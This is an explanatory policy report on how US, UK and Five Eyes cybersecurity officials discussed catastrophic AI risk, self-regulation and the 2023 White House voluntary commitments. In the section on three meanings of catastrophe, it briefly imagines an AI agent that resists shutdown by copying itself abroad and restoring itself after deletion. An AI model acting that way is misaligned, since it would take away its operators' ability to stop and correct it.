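# What government cybersecurity officials say about catastrophic AI risk and voluntary industry commitments

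## Who the officials are and what they were asked

Since 2023, heads and senior staff of national cybersecurity agencies have spoken publicly about the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a subject mostly outside their daily work. Interviewers, legislators and conference audiences have asked them whether this could happen, and whether the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, should restrain themselves until governments write rules. Jen Easterly, who then ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave an early answer to the second question in May 2023, when she called on developers to regulate themselves.

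Cybersecurity agencies defend government computers and help to protect critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power, water, hospitals, transport, telecommunications and payments. Private companies run much of this infrastructure, so the agencies spend a lot of their time persuading people they cannot command. Most of the agencies have no authority over AI developers. An official who asks developers for restraint may believe that promises work better than law, or she may be asking because her office allows nothing stronger, and it is often unclear from her words alone which reason applies. It also matters whether a director is giving her personal view of human extinction, her agency's assessment or government policy, and she may give all three in a single interview.

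### The American offices

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and describes itself as the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. Its strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued one that requires those agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them put off lesser ones. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the directive to AI, which it said was increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time to fix them.

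Directives seem to work on the agencies that receive them. GAO, the auditor that serves Congress, reviewed the five in force in December 2018 and found that they had often strengthened federal security. But CISA's "authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," the agency's Chris Butera told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. CISA "strongly encouraged" state governments and infrastructure operators to follow the June directive, as it had with an earlier one on cloud services.

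Congress has given CISA one power over private operators, which the agency cannot yet use. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA to write a rule under which operators must report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA planned to finalize the rule in September, but it still awaited White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once final, the rule would only require operators to report what had happened to them, and would not govern how anyone builds or releases an AI model.

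CISA also lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026), a September report from a conference where Nick Andersen spoke as acting director. By early November, Andersen was nearing the legal time limit on his acting role (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). Later that month, Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir, appeared before senators as the nominee for director. He avoided saying much about plans for the agency, according to *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). Meanwhile, the White House had left CISA out of its public discussion of a new AI task force. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without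 CISA, the group could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators.

The National Cyber Director works in the White House and coordinates US cybersecurity policy, but has little statutory power to command agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the director advises the President, monitors how agencies carry out the national strategy, reviews their budget proposals and prepares plans for responding to major attacks. The section does not change any other agency head's authority. DeBacker (2021) explains in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* that the director can object to an agency's budget but cannot make the agency change it, and can draft a response plan but needs the President to approve it.

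The President can get around this by delegating presidential powers to the office, which is allowed because the Senate confirms the director. DeBacker listed the Defense Production Act power to compel companies to hand over information as one that could be delegated. The director's influence therefore depends on the confidence of the President, who can also fire the director at will. Sean Cairncross, the third person to hold the post, took office in August 2025 after telling senators that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, put the office's staff at 85 and doubted that it was leading the government's response to AI.

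The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency and guards the government's most sensitive computers, the "national security systems" of the military and intelligence services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, of June 2026, lets the NSA's director send an emergency directive to the head of any agency that owns such a system. The directive can cover systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf. The memorandum allows the director only to "partner and collaborate" with the private sector in general.

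On 2 June 2026, President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the NSA's director the further task of deciding, after consulting other officials, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order places no duty on the developers of these models, who may choose whether to give the government early access to them.

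### Britain and the other Five Eyes members

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The ICO, the data protection regulator, describes the NCSC as the country's technical authority for cyber threats, which monitors incidents, issues warnings, assesses threats and gives technical advice to victims' regulators. The NCSC does not issue fines. The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* make GCHQ the national point of contact on network security and require it to co-operate with the enforcement authorities, which are separate bodies for different sectors.

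A bill before Parliament would keep this division of labour but give the enforcing side stronger powers. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, the Secretary of State, a cabinet minister, could order operators in water, energy, health, transport and some digital services to act against an imminent or live threat to national security. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* illustrates the NCSC's part with a hypothetical case in which a hostile state invades an ally, the NCSC judges that the threat to Britain has risen, and the minister then considers telling regulators to update their guidance. The bill would bring data centres under regulation, which matters to AI developers because they use them, but the government's list of regulated sectors has no category for frontier models. In *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations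 today* (2026), NCC Group expected the bill to become law in early 2027 and to take full effect by 2028–29.

In *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors* (1 April 2025), Jonathon Ellison, the NCSC's director of national resilience, backed new tools for regulators and new executive powers for ministers. The NCSC has no powers of its own, and Ellison described its role as raising awareness and guiding people towards good advice.

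Britain and the United States share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes partnership. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre are each part of a signals intelligence agency, as Britain's centre is. They mainly issue guidance, while ministers and sector regulators issue most orders to private operators. The five countries' agencies often publish advice together. A joint alert carries more authority than one from a single agency, but it is not binding.

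### Three meanings of catastrophe

Officials who call AI a potentially catastrophic risk can mean quite different events. The one closest to the agencies' daily work is the failure of essential services after a cyberattack. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, disrupted critical health services. Ellison cited the attack to show how deeply health care relies on online technology, and did not mention AI in connection with it. The attack was far from a national catastrophe. The fear about AI is that it could help attackers disrupt many hospitals at once, or the power grid that supplies them, for weeks.

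Someone might instead use AI to make a weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Although the sect had money and trained chemists, its sarin was impure. A model that could correct a group's chemistry, or guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, might supply the expertise that such groups have lacked. Such an attack may have nothing to do with network security.

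People can lose control of AI without anyone acting maliciously. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to keep its servers running. The agent treats its own shutdown as a fault to prevent, so it copies itself to rented machines abroad and restores itself each time engineers delete it. This is a bad incident for the company if the engineers stop the agent after a week, but if nobody can ever stop it and such systems keep acquiring money and computers, people have permanently lost control of their future. "Existential risk" means the risk of that outcome or of human extinction. "Catastrophic risk" covers very large harm short of either, such as mass casualties or a long failure of essential services.

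Officials do not always say which of these risks they mean, and their jobs prepare them better for some than for others. A cybersecurity chief has incident reports and intelligence on attacks against hospitals, but may know little more about loss of control than any attentive reader. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023), then chief executive of the NCSC, kept to cybersecurity and worried that "huge dystopian hype" about AI would distract from practical steps to secure it. This is a view about priorities and leaves open whether the dystopia could happen. The American order of June 2026 is similarly narrow. The NSA's director selects covered models by their cyber capabilities, so the order's definition would exclude a model that excelled at virology but was poor at hacking.

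### Dual use

Cybersecurity officials rarely describe AI as simply dangerous, because the same capability serves both protection and attack. In one speech, Cameron expected AI to make the detection of attacks faster and more accurate, but also to help foreign criminals write convincing fraudulent emails. In November 2026, Richard Horne, Cameron's successor, argued that people can now discover and exploit long-tolerated software flaws on a vast scale, but can also find and fix them faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, added that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of discoveries.

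Suppose a water utility runs its pumps with a commercial control program, and a model reads the program's code and finds that a certain malformed message gets past the password check. Whoever acts on this first benefits. A defender can report the flaw to the program's maker, who writes a patch for the utility to install, while an attacker can send such a message to the pumps.

In this hypothetical example, AI helps attackers more than defenders. The maker needs 10 days to write and test the patch, and the utility needs another 30 to install it because it cannot stop its pumps whenever it likes. The vulnerability is therefore fixed on day 40. Attackers who start on the same day and work by hand need 60 days, so they finish too late. If a model cuts their work to 5 days, the utility is exposed for 35 days. If the maker uses the same model and has the patch ready in 2 days, the vulnerability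 is fixed on day 32, which still leaves 27 days of exposure. Installation takes 30 of those 32 days, and a better model does little to shorten it because it depends on maintenance schedules and staffing. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what the maker changed.

Much of what the agencies ask for follows from this arithmetic. The June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary industry participation, to find flaws and co-ordinate the distribution of patches. It also directed CISA to help small operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools. Cameron and the Five Eyes agencies also advocated software that is secure by design, meaning that the maker builds security in from the start so users need not add it later. Removing a flaw before release avoids the race to patch it, but this does little for the old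 programs already running the pumps.

Dual use also complicates calls for restraint. A developer that holds back a model good at finding flaws keeps it from water utilities as well as attackers, and the attackers may get a similar model elsewhere. This is why officials often discuss who should have access first, and less often whether a company should build the model at all.

### From self-regulation to binding rules

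Forms of restraint differ mainly in what happens to a company that refuses. Under self-regulation, companies set and enforce their own limits, alone or together, without being legally required to. For example, a developer might decide never to release a model that can hack into a bank without human help. If the developer later changes its mind, outsiders can complain but cannot enforce the limit.

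A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company isn't legally required to make or keep. Governments often negotiate these promises with several competing companies at once, which makes each company less afraid of bearing the burden alone. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. These risks are weaker deterrents when the promise is vague, because it is then hard to tell whether the company has broken it.

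Voluntary testing lets government staff examine the model itself. Frazier noted that by June 2026 leading developers had agreed to tests by CAISI, the US government centre at the standards institute NIST that examines frontier models. That month's order also offers developers an arrangement in which they give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called this "voluntary in form" but pointed to the machinery it creates, including classified benchmarks. A later government could use the same machinery to run a compulsory scheme.

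The current administration has disclaimed that intention. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that some administration officials had earlier likened their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before they are sold. But the signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This clause limits only what officials may do under that section, so Congress could still pass a law requiring licences.

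British ministers have proposed a middle course between voluntary commitments and binding rules for a related problem, risky suppliers to essential services. NCC Group describes a voluntary scheme in which ministers could block a purchase or have a product removed if co-operation failed. A company negotiating under such a scheme knows the possible consequences of refusing. Binding rules go further by applying the duty to all companies and penalising those that ignore it.

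A recurring question in the officials' statements from 2023 onwards is whether voluntary action is a step towards binding rules or a substitute for them. Officials who see it as a step should be able to say what comes next, such as a bill, a deadline or a power held in reserve, while those who see it as a substitute will tend to present the promises as evidence that a law is unnecessary. Voluntary action meant as a step can in time become a substitute if the binding rules are never finished. In the United States, incident reporting relied on voluntary cooperation until Congress passed the 2022 law, and the rule that would make reporting compulsory was still unfinished in November 2026.

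## April to July 2023: officials respond to the extinction warning

Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, treated voluntary action as a step towards law. When she asked AI companies to regulate themselves on 31 May 2023, she had already spent two months telling audiences that the United States needed binding rules for AI and had none. She had held her post since July 2021, after two decades in the army and senior jobs in counterterrorism at the White House and in resilience at Morgan Stanley. In early 2023 she was campaigning for software that is secure by design, and much of what she said about AI extended that campaign.

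### A technology without a legal regime

In March 2023 scientists and technology leaders published an open letter asking AI laboratories to slow down so that others could study the risks. On 3 April Easterly told journalists that the letter "didn't land very well", but that the conversation was important and the subject worried her a lot, according to the National Press Foundation's *Like Nukes Last Century, AI is Most Powerful Technology This Century* (2023).

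Someone there asked whether existing legal powers were enough to guide AI as it spread into critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government IT, Easterly answered that engineers had created the internet without security in mind. Software companies then had little incentive to make safe products, she said, so a multibillion-dollar cybersecurity industry grew up to add protection afterwards. She said social media companies had moved fast and damaged children's mental health. Now companies were deploying AI "without any legal barriers, without any regulation", and terrorists, criminals and hostile states could turn such capabilities into weapons, including through genetic engineering and biotechnology. She called this "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century".

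Taken literally, "without any legal barriers" was an overstatement, because hacking a hospital was a crime in 2023 whether or not the hacker used a chatbot. But the United States had no law on how companies build and release AI models, and Easterly wanted the government to work out the rules "in the very near term".

She may not have meant AI alone, because she had just listed cyber weapons, genetic engineering and biotechnology when she said that "these" were the most powerful capabilities, and maybe weapons, of the century. The Record's *CISA director*, a news report of the same event, replaced her opening words with "AI is". That is probably what she meant, because on 3 April she had named AI by itself as the most powerful technology of the century.

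Easterly did so again on 5 May, in the keynote that opened the second day of a security summit in Nashville (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt hosts Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats*, 2023). The day before, White House officials had met the heads of leading AI companies, who agreed to let hackers probe their models at a conference later that year. Easterly predicted that AI would be both the most powerful capability and the most powerful weapon of the time, and that one person would use it to plan a dinner party and another to plan a terrorist attack. According to CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the ‘most powerful weapon’*, she imagined AI giving terrorists and criminals instructions and shopping lists for cyber, chemical and biological weapons. She added that this was "not even the worst case scenario", but CyberScoop did not report what she thought the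 worst case was.

She told the audience that the consequences of putting speed before security had so far been "pretty steep but not existential", "but AI is different". Before the extinction statement, this was the closest she came to describing an existential risk in her own voice. But her examples, chemical and biological attacks by terrorists, are catastrophic risks, not existential ones. Speakers also use "existential" loosely to mean "extremely serious", so the remark is weak evidence that she expected extinction.

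Easterly thought there was little time to act. She expected OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to release GPT-5 shortly before the 2024 election (it was released in August 2025). She favoured "smart use of regulation", and IT Brew's *CISA chief Jen Easterly warns AI is outpacing US’s ability to regulate* reported that she pointed to two existing documents as possible forerunners of firmer rules: the White House's "AI bill of rights", which is a list of principles, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Neither document bound any company. She also wanted CISA to use AI, for instance to review code and to translate old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors.

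### The extinction statement and Easterly's reply

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a signed statement of 22 words. The signers wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, as it should be for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale.

More than 350 people had signed the statement, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, were also signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names two people well known in computer security: Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Dawn Song, whom it calls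 the most cited scholar in security and privacy.

The signers did not explain how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. The organisers chose to leave this out. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message and that a short text could unite people who disagreed about remedies (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). According to its preamble, the statement was meant to open up discussion of severe risks that people found hard to raise (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

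Easterly spoke the next morning at an event in Washington that Axios (2023) had announced in a newsletter on the day of the statement. The newsletter's main article predicted that the world would regulate AI internationally only after an AI catastrophe. Easterly also talked about China. A week earlier, CISA and its Five Eyes partners had published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a Beijing-linked hacking group that was targeting infrastructure operators' networks. She said a war over Taiwan would probably bring cyberattacks on American transport and pipelines. She called China and AI "the two epoch defining challenges of our time", according to Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says*.

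She said that when 350 experts warn of possible extinction, "there's a lot to worry about there", and that the country had to understand and manage AI quickly. She said companies must build AI, like other technology, with security and safety from the start. She expected it to make life easier for ordinary people but also for adversaries, who would use it for disinformation, cyberattacks and "all kinds of weapons". She urged the signers and AI developers in general to consider self-regulation "while we're trying to put a regulatory framework in place", and asked what they could do to slow the technology down "so we don't cause an extinction event for humanity".

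VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI* also reports that Easterly told the signers they should come together and do something about it "if you actually think that these capabilities can lead to extinction of humanity". She was holding them to their own belief, since someone who thinks his product might kill everyone has a reason to act now, before any law compels him. She could make that argument even if she thought extinction very unlikely, and the word "actually" may hint at some doubt about whether the signers meant what they had signed.

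Her other remarks were less guarded. She said there was "a lot to worry about", and she dropped the "if" when she asked the makers to avoid an extinction event. On balance she seems to have taken the danger seriously because of the people who had warned of it. She gave no probability, did not explain how extinction would happen and cited no finding by CISA's analysts. Her remarks read as a personal response to other people's expertise, and they do not show that the US government had assessed the risk and found it real.

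Easterly asked companies to slow down but did not say which models she meant, how long companies should hold them back, or who would decide when to resume. The March open letter was more specific, calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, although few people at the leading laboratories signed it. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could in principle have agreed to slow down together, but Meta would have remained free to continue. Easterly urged AI developers to "come together", but she could not have enforced an agreement because CISA has no authority over them.

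The signers could reply that they had already asked the government for rules. Earlier in May, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention. Roose reported that Altman also supported compulsory licences for makers of the most advanced models, and that he and two colleagues had proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Easterly was asking the companies for restraint until rules arrived. She had the stronger argument on one point, since a company that wants licensing in future can still slow down now.

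### Self-regulation as a stopgap

On 31 May Easterly described self-regulation as covering the time it would take the government to put its own framework in place. She explained this more fully on 12 June in an interview before an audience at Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute think tank.

Easterly complained there that the extinction statement was "just 22 words that said nothing more". Hendrycks had seen the brevity as a way to build agreement, but Easterly thought the statement required too little of its signers. She thought that anyone developing AI had a responsibility to help establish regulation and guard rails against malicious use.

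The interviewer then asked what companies could usefully do now, since developers elsewhere would carry on even if American companies slowed down. Easterly answered that even experts did not fully understand these systems, which were already producing results nobody had expected, and that this should give everyone pause. That answer was the closest she came to the idea of losing control of AI, but she did not repeat her request to slow down and soon returned to regulation.

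She said there would "ultimately" have to be some regulation of "the licensing and the use of these capabilities", but writing it would take a very long time, so there had to be "some self-regulation in the interim". She thought the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, was not very different from NIST's voluntary framework "except it has teeth to it". She acknowledged that American companies had significant objections to the act but did not endorse them.

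Her case for a stopgap depends on the danger from AI growing much faster than governments can legislate, so that much of it would be present before a law passed. She told the Aspen audience that large language models were progressing three times as fast as Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, and so were doubling every 6 months rather than every 18. If Congress took three years to pass a law, something that doubles every 18 months would grow fourfold in that time, and something that doubles every 6 months would grow 64-fold. She did not say what was doubling, and progress in AI has no single unit, so the figures are only an illustration.

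The plan's weakness is that it relies on the people whose incentives Easterly distrusted. Earlier in the same interview, she had explained that software was insecure because companies had for decades put features and speed to market ahead of safety, and customers had no clear way to demand anything better. AI companies faced the same pressure. She also had no answer for what would happen if the interim lasted. Discussing software, she said that Ralph Nader published his attack on unsafe cars in 1965 and that a seat belt law followed around 1983. (Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and the first state laws on wearing them came in the 1980s.) She hoped that software would take less time. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. FIA's *AI and quantum are reshaping cyber risk* reported that by November 2025 Easterly, then out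 of office, had concluded that "self-policing isn't enough".

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Easterly compared AI with nuclear weapons on 3 and 6 April and again at Aspen. She argued that governments built nuclear weapons and had good reason to keep them safe and not use them, whereas AI is built by companies whose duty is to maximise profit for their shareholders. She concluded that AI needs rules from outside the companies. At Aspen she added that if the United States can talk to its adversaries about nuclear weapons, it should probably talk to them about AI.

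Easterly's account is only partly right. Government ownership alone did not stop the United States from dropping two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country could retaliate in kind. The strong disincentive she described came after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and both governments had to fear retaliation. AI companies face no comparable fear. A company that releases a risky model expects its rivals to release similar ones, which gives it a reason to hurry.

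Government officials have no shareholders, but they too can accept danger for the sake of speed, and they did not always keep nuclear weapons safe. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. The air force was keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground, but this made accidents more likely.

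The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on use. A nuclear weapon can serve its purpose without being fired, but people build AI to use it, as Easterly's dinner party example shows. A policy of never using AI would give up the benefits she expected from it. Bombs also require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track, whereas someone who copies an AI model's files has the whole model.

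Nuclear power stations are a better comparison for what she proposed. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors if they held a government licence. Those companies also sought profit from a dangerous technology, and the state set conditions they had to meet before operating it. This is close to the licensing that Easterly mentioned at Aspen and that Altman supported.

In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks also cited the world's co-operation to reduce the risk of nuclear war as a model for AI. That co-operation developed slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970. If AI advances anywhere near as fast as Easterly believed, a similar delay would leave a generation of models under no international rules.

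### Lindy Cameron at Chatham House

Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive, spoke at Chatham House, a London think tank, on 14 June, two weeks after the extinction statement. She complained about "dystopian hype" only at the end and spent the rest of the speech on practical work.

Cameron's argument started from the 1990s, when she was a management consultant and start-ups were appearing everywhere to exploit the internet. She recalled that people gave little thought to security because they assumed the internet would be benign and its users would behave responsibly. "How wrong we were," she said. Criminals and hostile states were still exploiting weaknesses from the internet's early days because later systems were built on the same flawed foundations. She thought AI was now at a similar point. If developers failed to predict attacks, they would design weaknesses into systems on which others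 would build, and neither later repairs nor careful users could be relied on to make up for it.

She then set out three priorities for her agency. The first was to help organisations understand the risks of the AI they use. Some of these risks are new, such as data tampering. A machine learning system learns its rules from data, so an attacker who alters the data can make the system misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. Other risks come from ordinary carelessness, as when an employee pastes a confidential document into a chatbot.

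The NCSC also wanted defenders to gain as much as possible from AI, and Cameron said that companies selling AI tools for cyber defence could help the British economy. Her remaining priority was to learn how hostile states and criminals were using AI and to disrupt them. She said that China was positioning itself to lead the world in AI, and that Britain must assume China would use success to seek a dominant role in global affairs.

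In July she raised the difficulty of late repairs again in an interview for the BBC's *AI must have better security, says top cyber official*. She said the models' scale and complexity would make security much harder to add later if developers neglected the basic principles early on. An engineer can often find and rewrite the faulty lines in a conventional program, but a large model has no such lines because what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers. Lorenzo Cavallaro, a computer scientist at University College London, told the BBC that investigators can identify poisoned training data only in retrospect. The developer may then have to train the model again.

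The BBC described an attack on AI in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an image recognition system mistook it for a speed limit sign, a serious error for a self-driving car. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, warned in the same article that attacks could be "devastating" once AI helped to run utilities and deliver food. This is a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, but Cameron discussed only who should prevent such attacks. She wanted the producers of AI to think about security and did not want consumers to have to worry about it.

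### How far Easterly and Cameron disagreed

They hardly differed on computer security. Both blamed the internet's troubles on the people who built it and left security until later, and wanted AI companies to avoid repeating the mistake. In April 2023, CISA had published its principles for secure software with agencies from six other countries, including Britain.

Cameron's view of the extinction warning is less clear. She did not name the statement or anyone who had signed it, and she gave no estimate of the risk. "Hype" suggests exaggeration, and her audience could easily have heard it as a rebuke to the statement. But someone could share her worry about distraction whether they put the chance of extinction at one in ten or at zero.

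Cameron was mainly concerned with protecting AI systems from attackers, while Easterly was mainly concerned with what people might do with AI. A company that followed Cameron's advice perfectly, so that nobody could poison, steal or trick its model, could still use the model to cause harm or lose control of it. Good security would reduce some catastrophic risks, such as the theft of a model that can help make weapons, but it would not resolve the signers' concern about extinction.

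Cameron and Easterly disagreed on one practical point, the pace of AI development. Cameron observed that security often comes second when development is fast, and she asked developers to build it in as they went, but she did not ask them to slow down. She praised an AI industry that employed 50,000 people in Britain and quoted the Prime Minister's "sense of urgency" about making the country the best place for technology businesses. As a serving official, she could hardly have called for a slowdown without contradicting government policy. Slowing AI development was not the Biden administration's policy either, which is a further reason to treat Easterly's request for a slowdown as her own view.

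Easterly's reply on 31 May is a small piece of evidence against Cameron's fear of distraction. Nextgov noted that Easterly had been pressing software companies for months to put security first and now reframed that demand to address AI. The extinction warning gave her a larger audience for advice that Cameron also wanted people to hear. A company's directors might still react as Cameron feared if they debated extinction and never asked who could tamper with their training data. Judging by their statements, the two women differed more about what a cybersecurity chief should talk about than about how dangerous AI is.

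### Joyce, Nakasone and Khoury

Other officials kept closer to Cameron's subjects. Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director, discussed AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 11 April (Federal Times, *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to empower hacks, NSA cyber boss warns*, 2023). He said ChatGPT would make hackers faster and help foreign ones write convincing English, but he did not expect it to automate every attack in the next year or to find all the unknown flaws in a piece of software. He thought "super AI hacking" would not replace human hackers in the near term.

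Joyce's own analysts faced a different obstacle, according to the transcript in CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*. Models generate false information, which the NSA cannot pass to the President. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time could still help people decide what to read first. Joyce therefore regarded AI as a tool for analysts and said it would "definitely" not replace them. He also assumed that China and others would try to steal leading American models, as they had stolen earlier inventions, to avoid the cost of developing their own. The only allusion to machines turning on people was the moderator's joke that he had prepared by watching *Terminator 3*.

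Later that month Joyce spoke at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the audience to "buckle up" and expected successful attacks using AI within a year, but did not expect a "magical technical capability" that would exploit everything. He was also enthusiastic about using AI for defence, where it could scan huge volumes of computer logs and match what it found to known flaws. Joyce did not mention extinction on either occasion, but both came before the statement of 30 May, so the omission was not a response to it.

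The NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, spoke at the same Vanderbilt summit as Easterly. He told the student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, that AI would change life even more than the smartphone had, and that the country needed safeguards so that AI did not "attack the foundations of our nation" (*General Paul Nakasone and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Director Jen Easterly*, 2023). The example he gave later in the interview was foreign propaganda, which generative AI could produce in moments instead of months. He too was speaking before the extinction statement, and he did not mention extinction.

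In July, after the extinction warning, Sami Khoury, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, told Reuters that his agency had seen people use AI to write phishing emails, malicious code and disinformation. Unlike Joyce, who had mostly made predictions, Khoury claimed that attacks were already under way, but he gave no details or evidence. He thought AI was still some way from writing good exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, because that takes a lot of skill. He was concerned that models were changing too quickly for anyone to understand their malicious uses before release. "Who knows what's coming around the corner," he said in Reuters' *Exclusive-AI being used for hacking and misinfo, top Canadian cyber official says* (2023).

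His agency had covered similar ground in guidance on generative AI published on 14 July. The guidance warned organisations that AI could make attacks more effective, for instance by improving targeted phishing emails, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Canadian Centre for Cyber Security Provides Guidance on Cyber Risks*. The Reuters article contains no remark by Khoury about extinction and does not show whether the reporter asked him about it.

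## July 2023 to January 2025: promises, guidelines and pledges

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after Easterly called for self-regulation, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public promises at the White House about testing and securing their AI models. Her call probably did not cause this, because the White House had been discussing voluntary measures with leading developers since May. She had also asked for a slowdown, which none of the seven companies promised.

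### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangers, using their own staff and outsiders;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and dishonest employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
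5. develop ways for people to tell when AI has made a recording or an image;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first promise, which bears most directly on catastrophic risk, commits the companies to "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harm. For example, a virologist might spend a week asking a model for help with each step of growing a dangerous virus, to see whether a novice could follow the answers. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and to whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They would also examine what happens when a model controls physical systems and, to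 address loss of control, whether it can copy itself.

The companies promised to look for dangerous capabilities and report what they found, but they did not promise to act on the results in any other way, such as by holding back a dangerous model. According to the passage on hacking, such a capability "might be appropriate to include in a system" because defenders can use it too. The White House wrote in the preface that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but the companies' own list contains no such rule.

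The third promise is to protect model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. A thief who copies them can also remove the model's safeguards. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The companies agreed to keep weights in a secure environment, limit access to people whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats.

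That programme must be consistent with how each company protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a company that guards its other secrets badly could guard its weights badly too. The promise also covers only unreleased weights. Three days before the announcement, Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, and it remained free to do the same with later models.

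The July text applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded every model already on sale. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a company releases a new model. If it means the release day, the text doesn't cover a new model that is more powerful than GPT-4 but not more powerful than rivals' latest models.

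Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold so that the promises cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. That made sense for companies well behind the leaders. But the new text also let them limit red-teaming to the dangers "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification missing from the July version. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

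### How long the promises last

Both versions have the same duration clause, in which the companies "intend" the promises to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, states more strongly that the commitments "will remain in effect" until then. The clause expresses only an intention, so a company could give up the promises early without breaking it.

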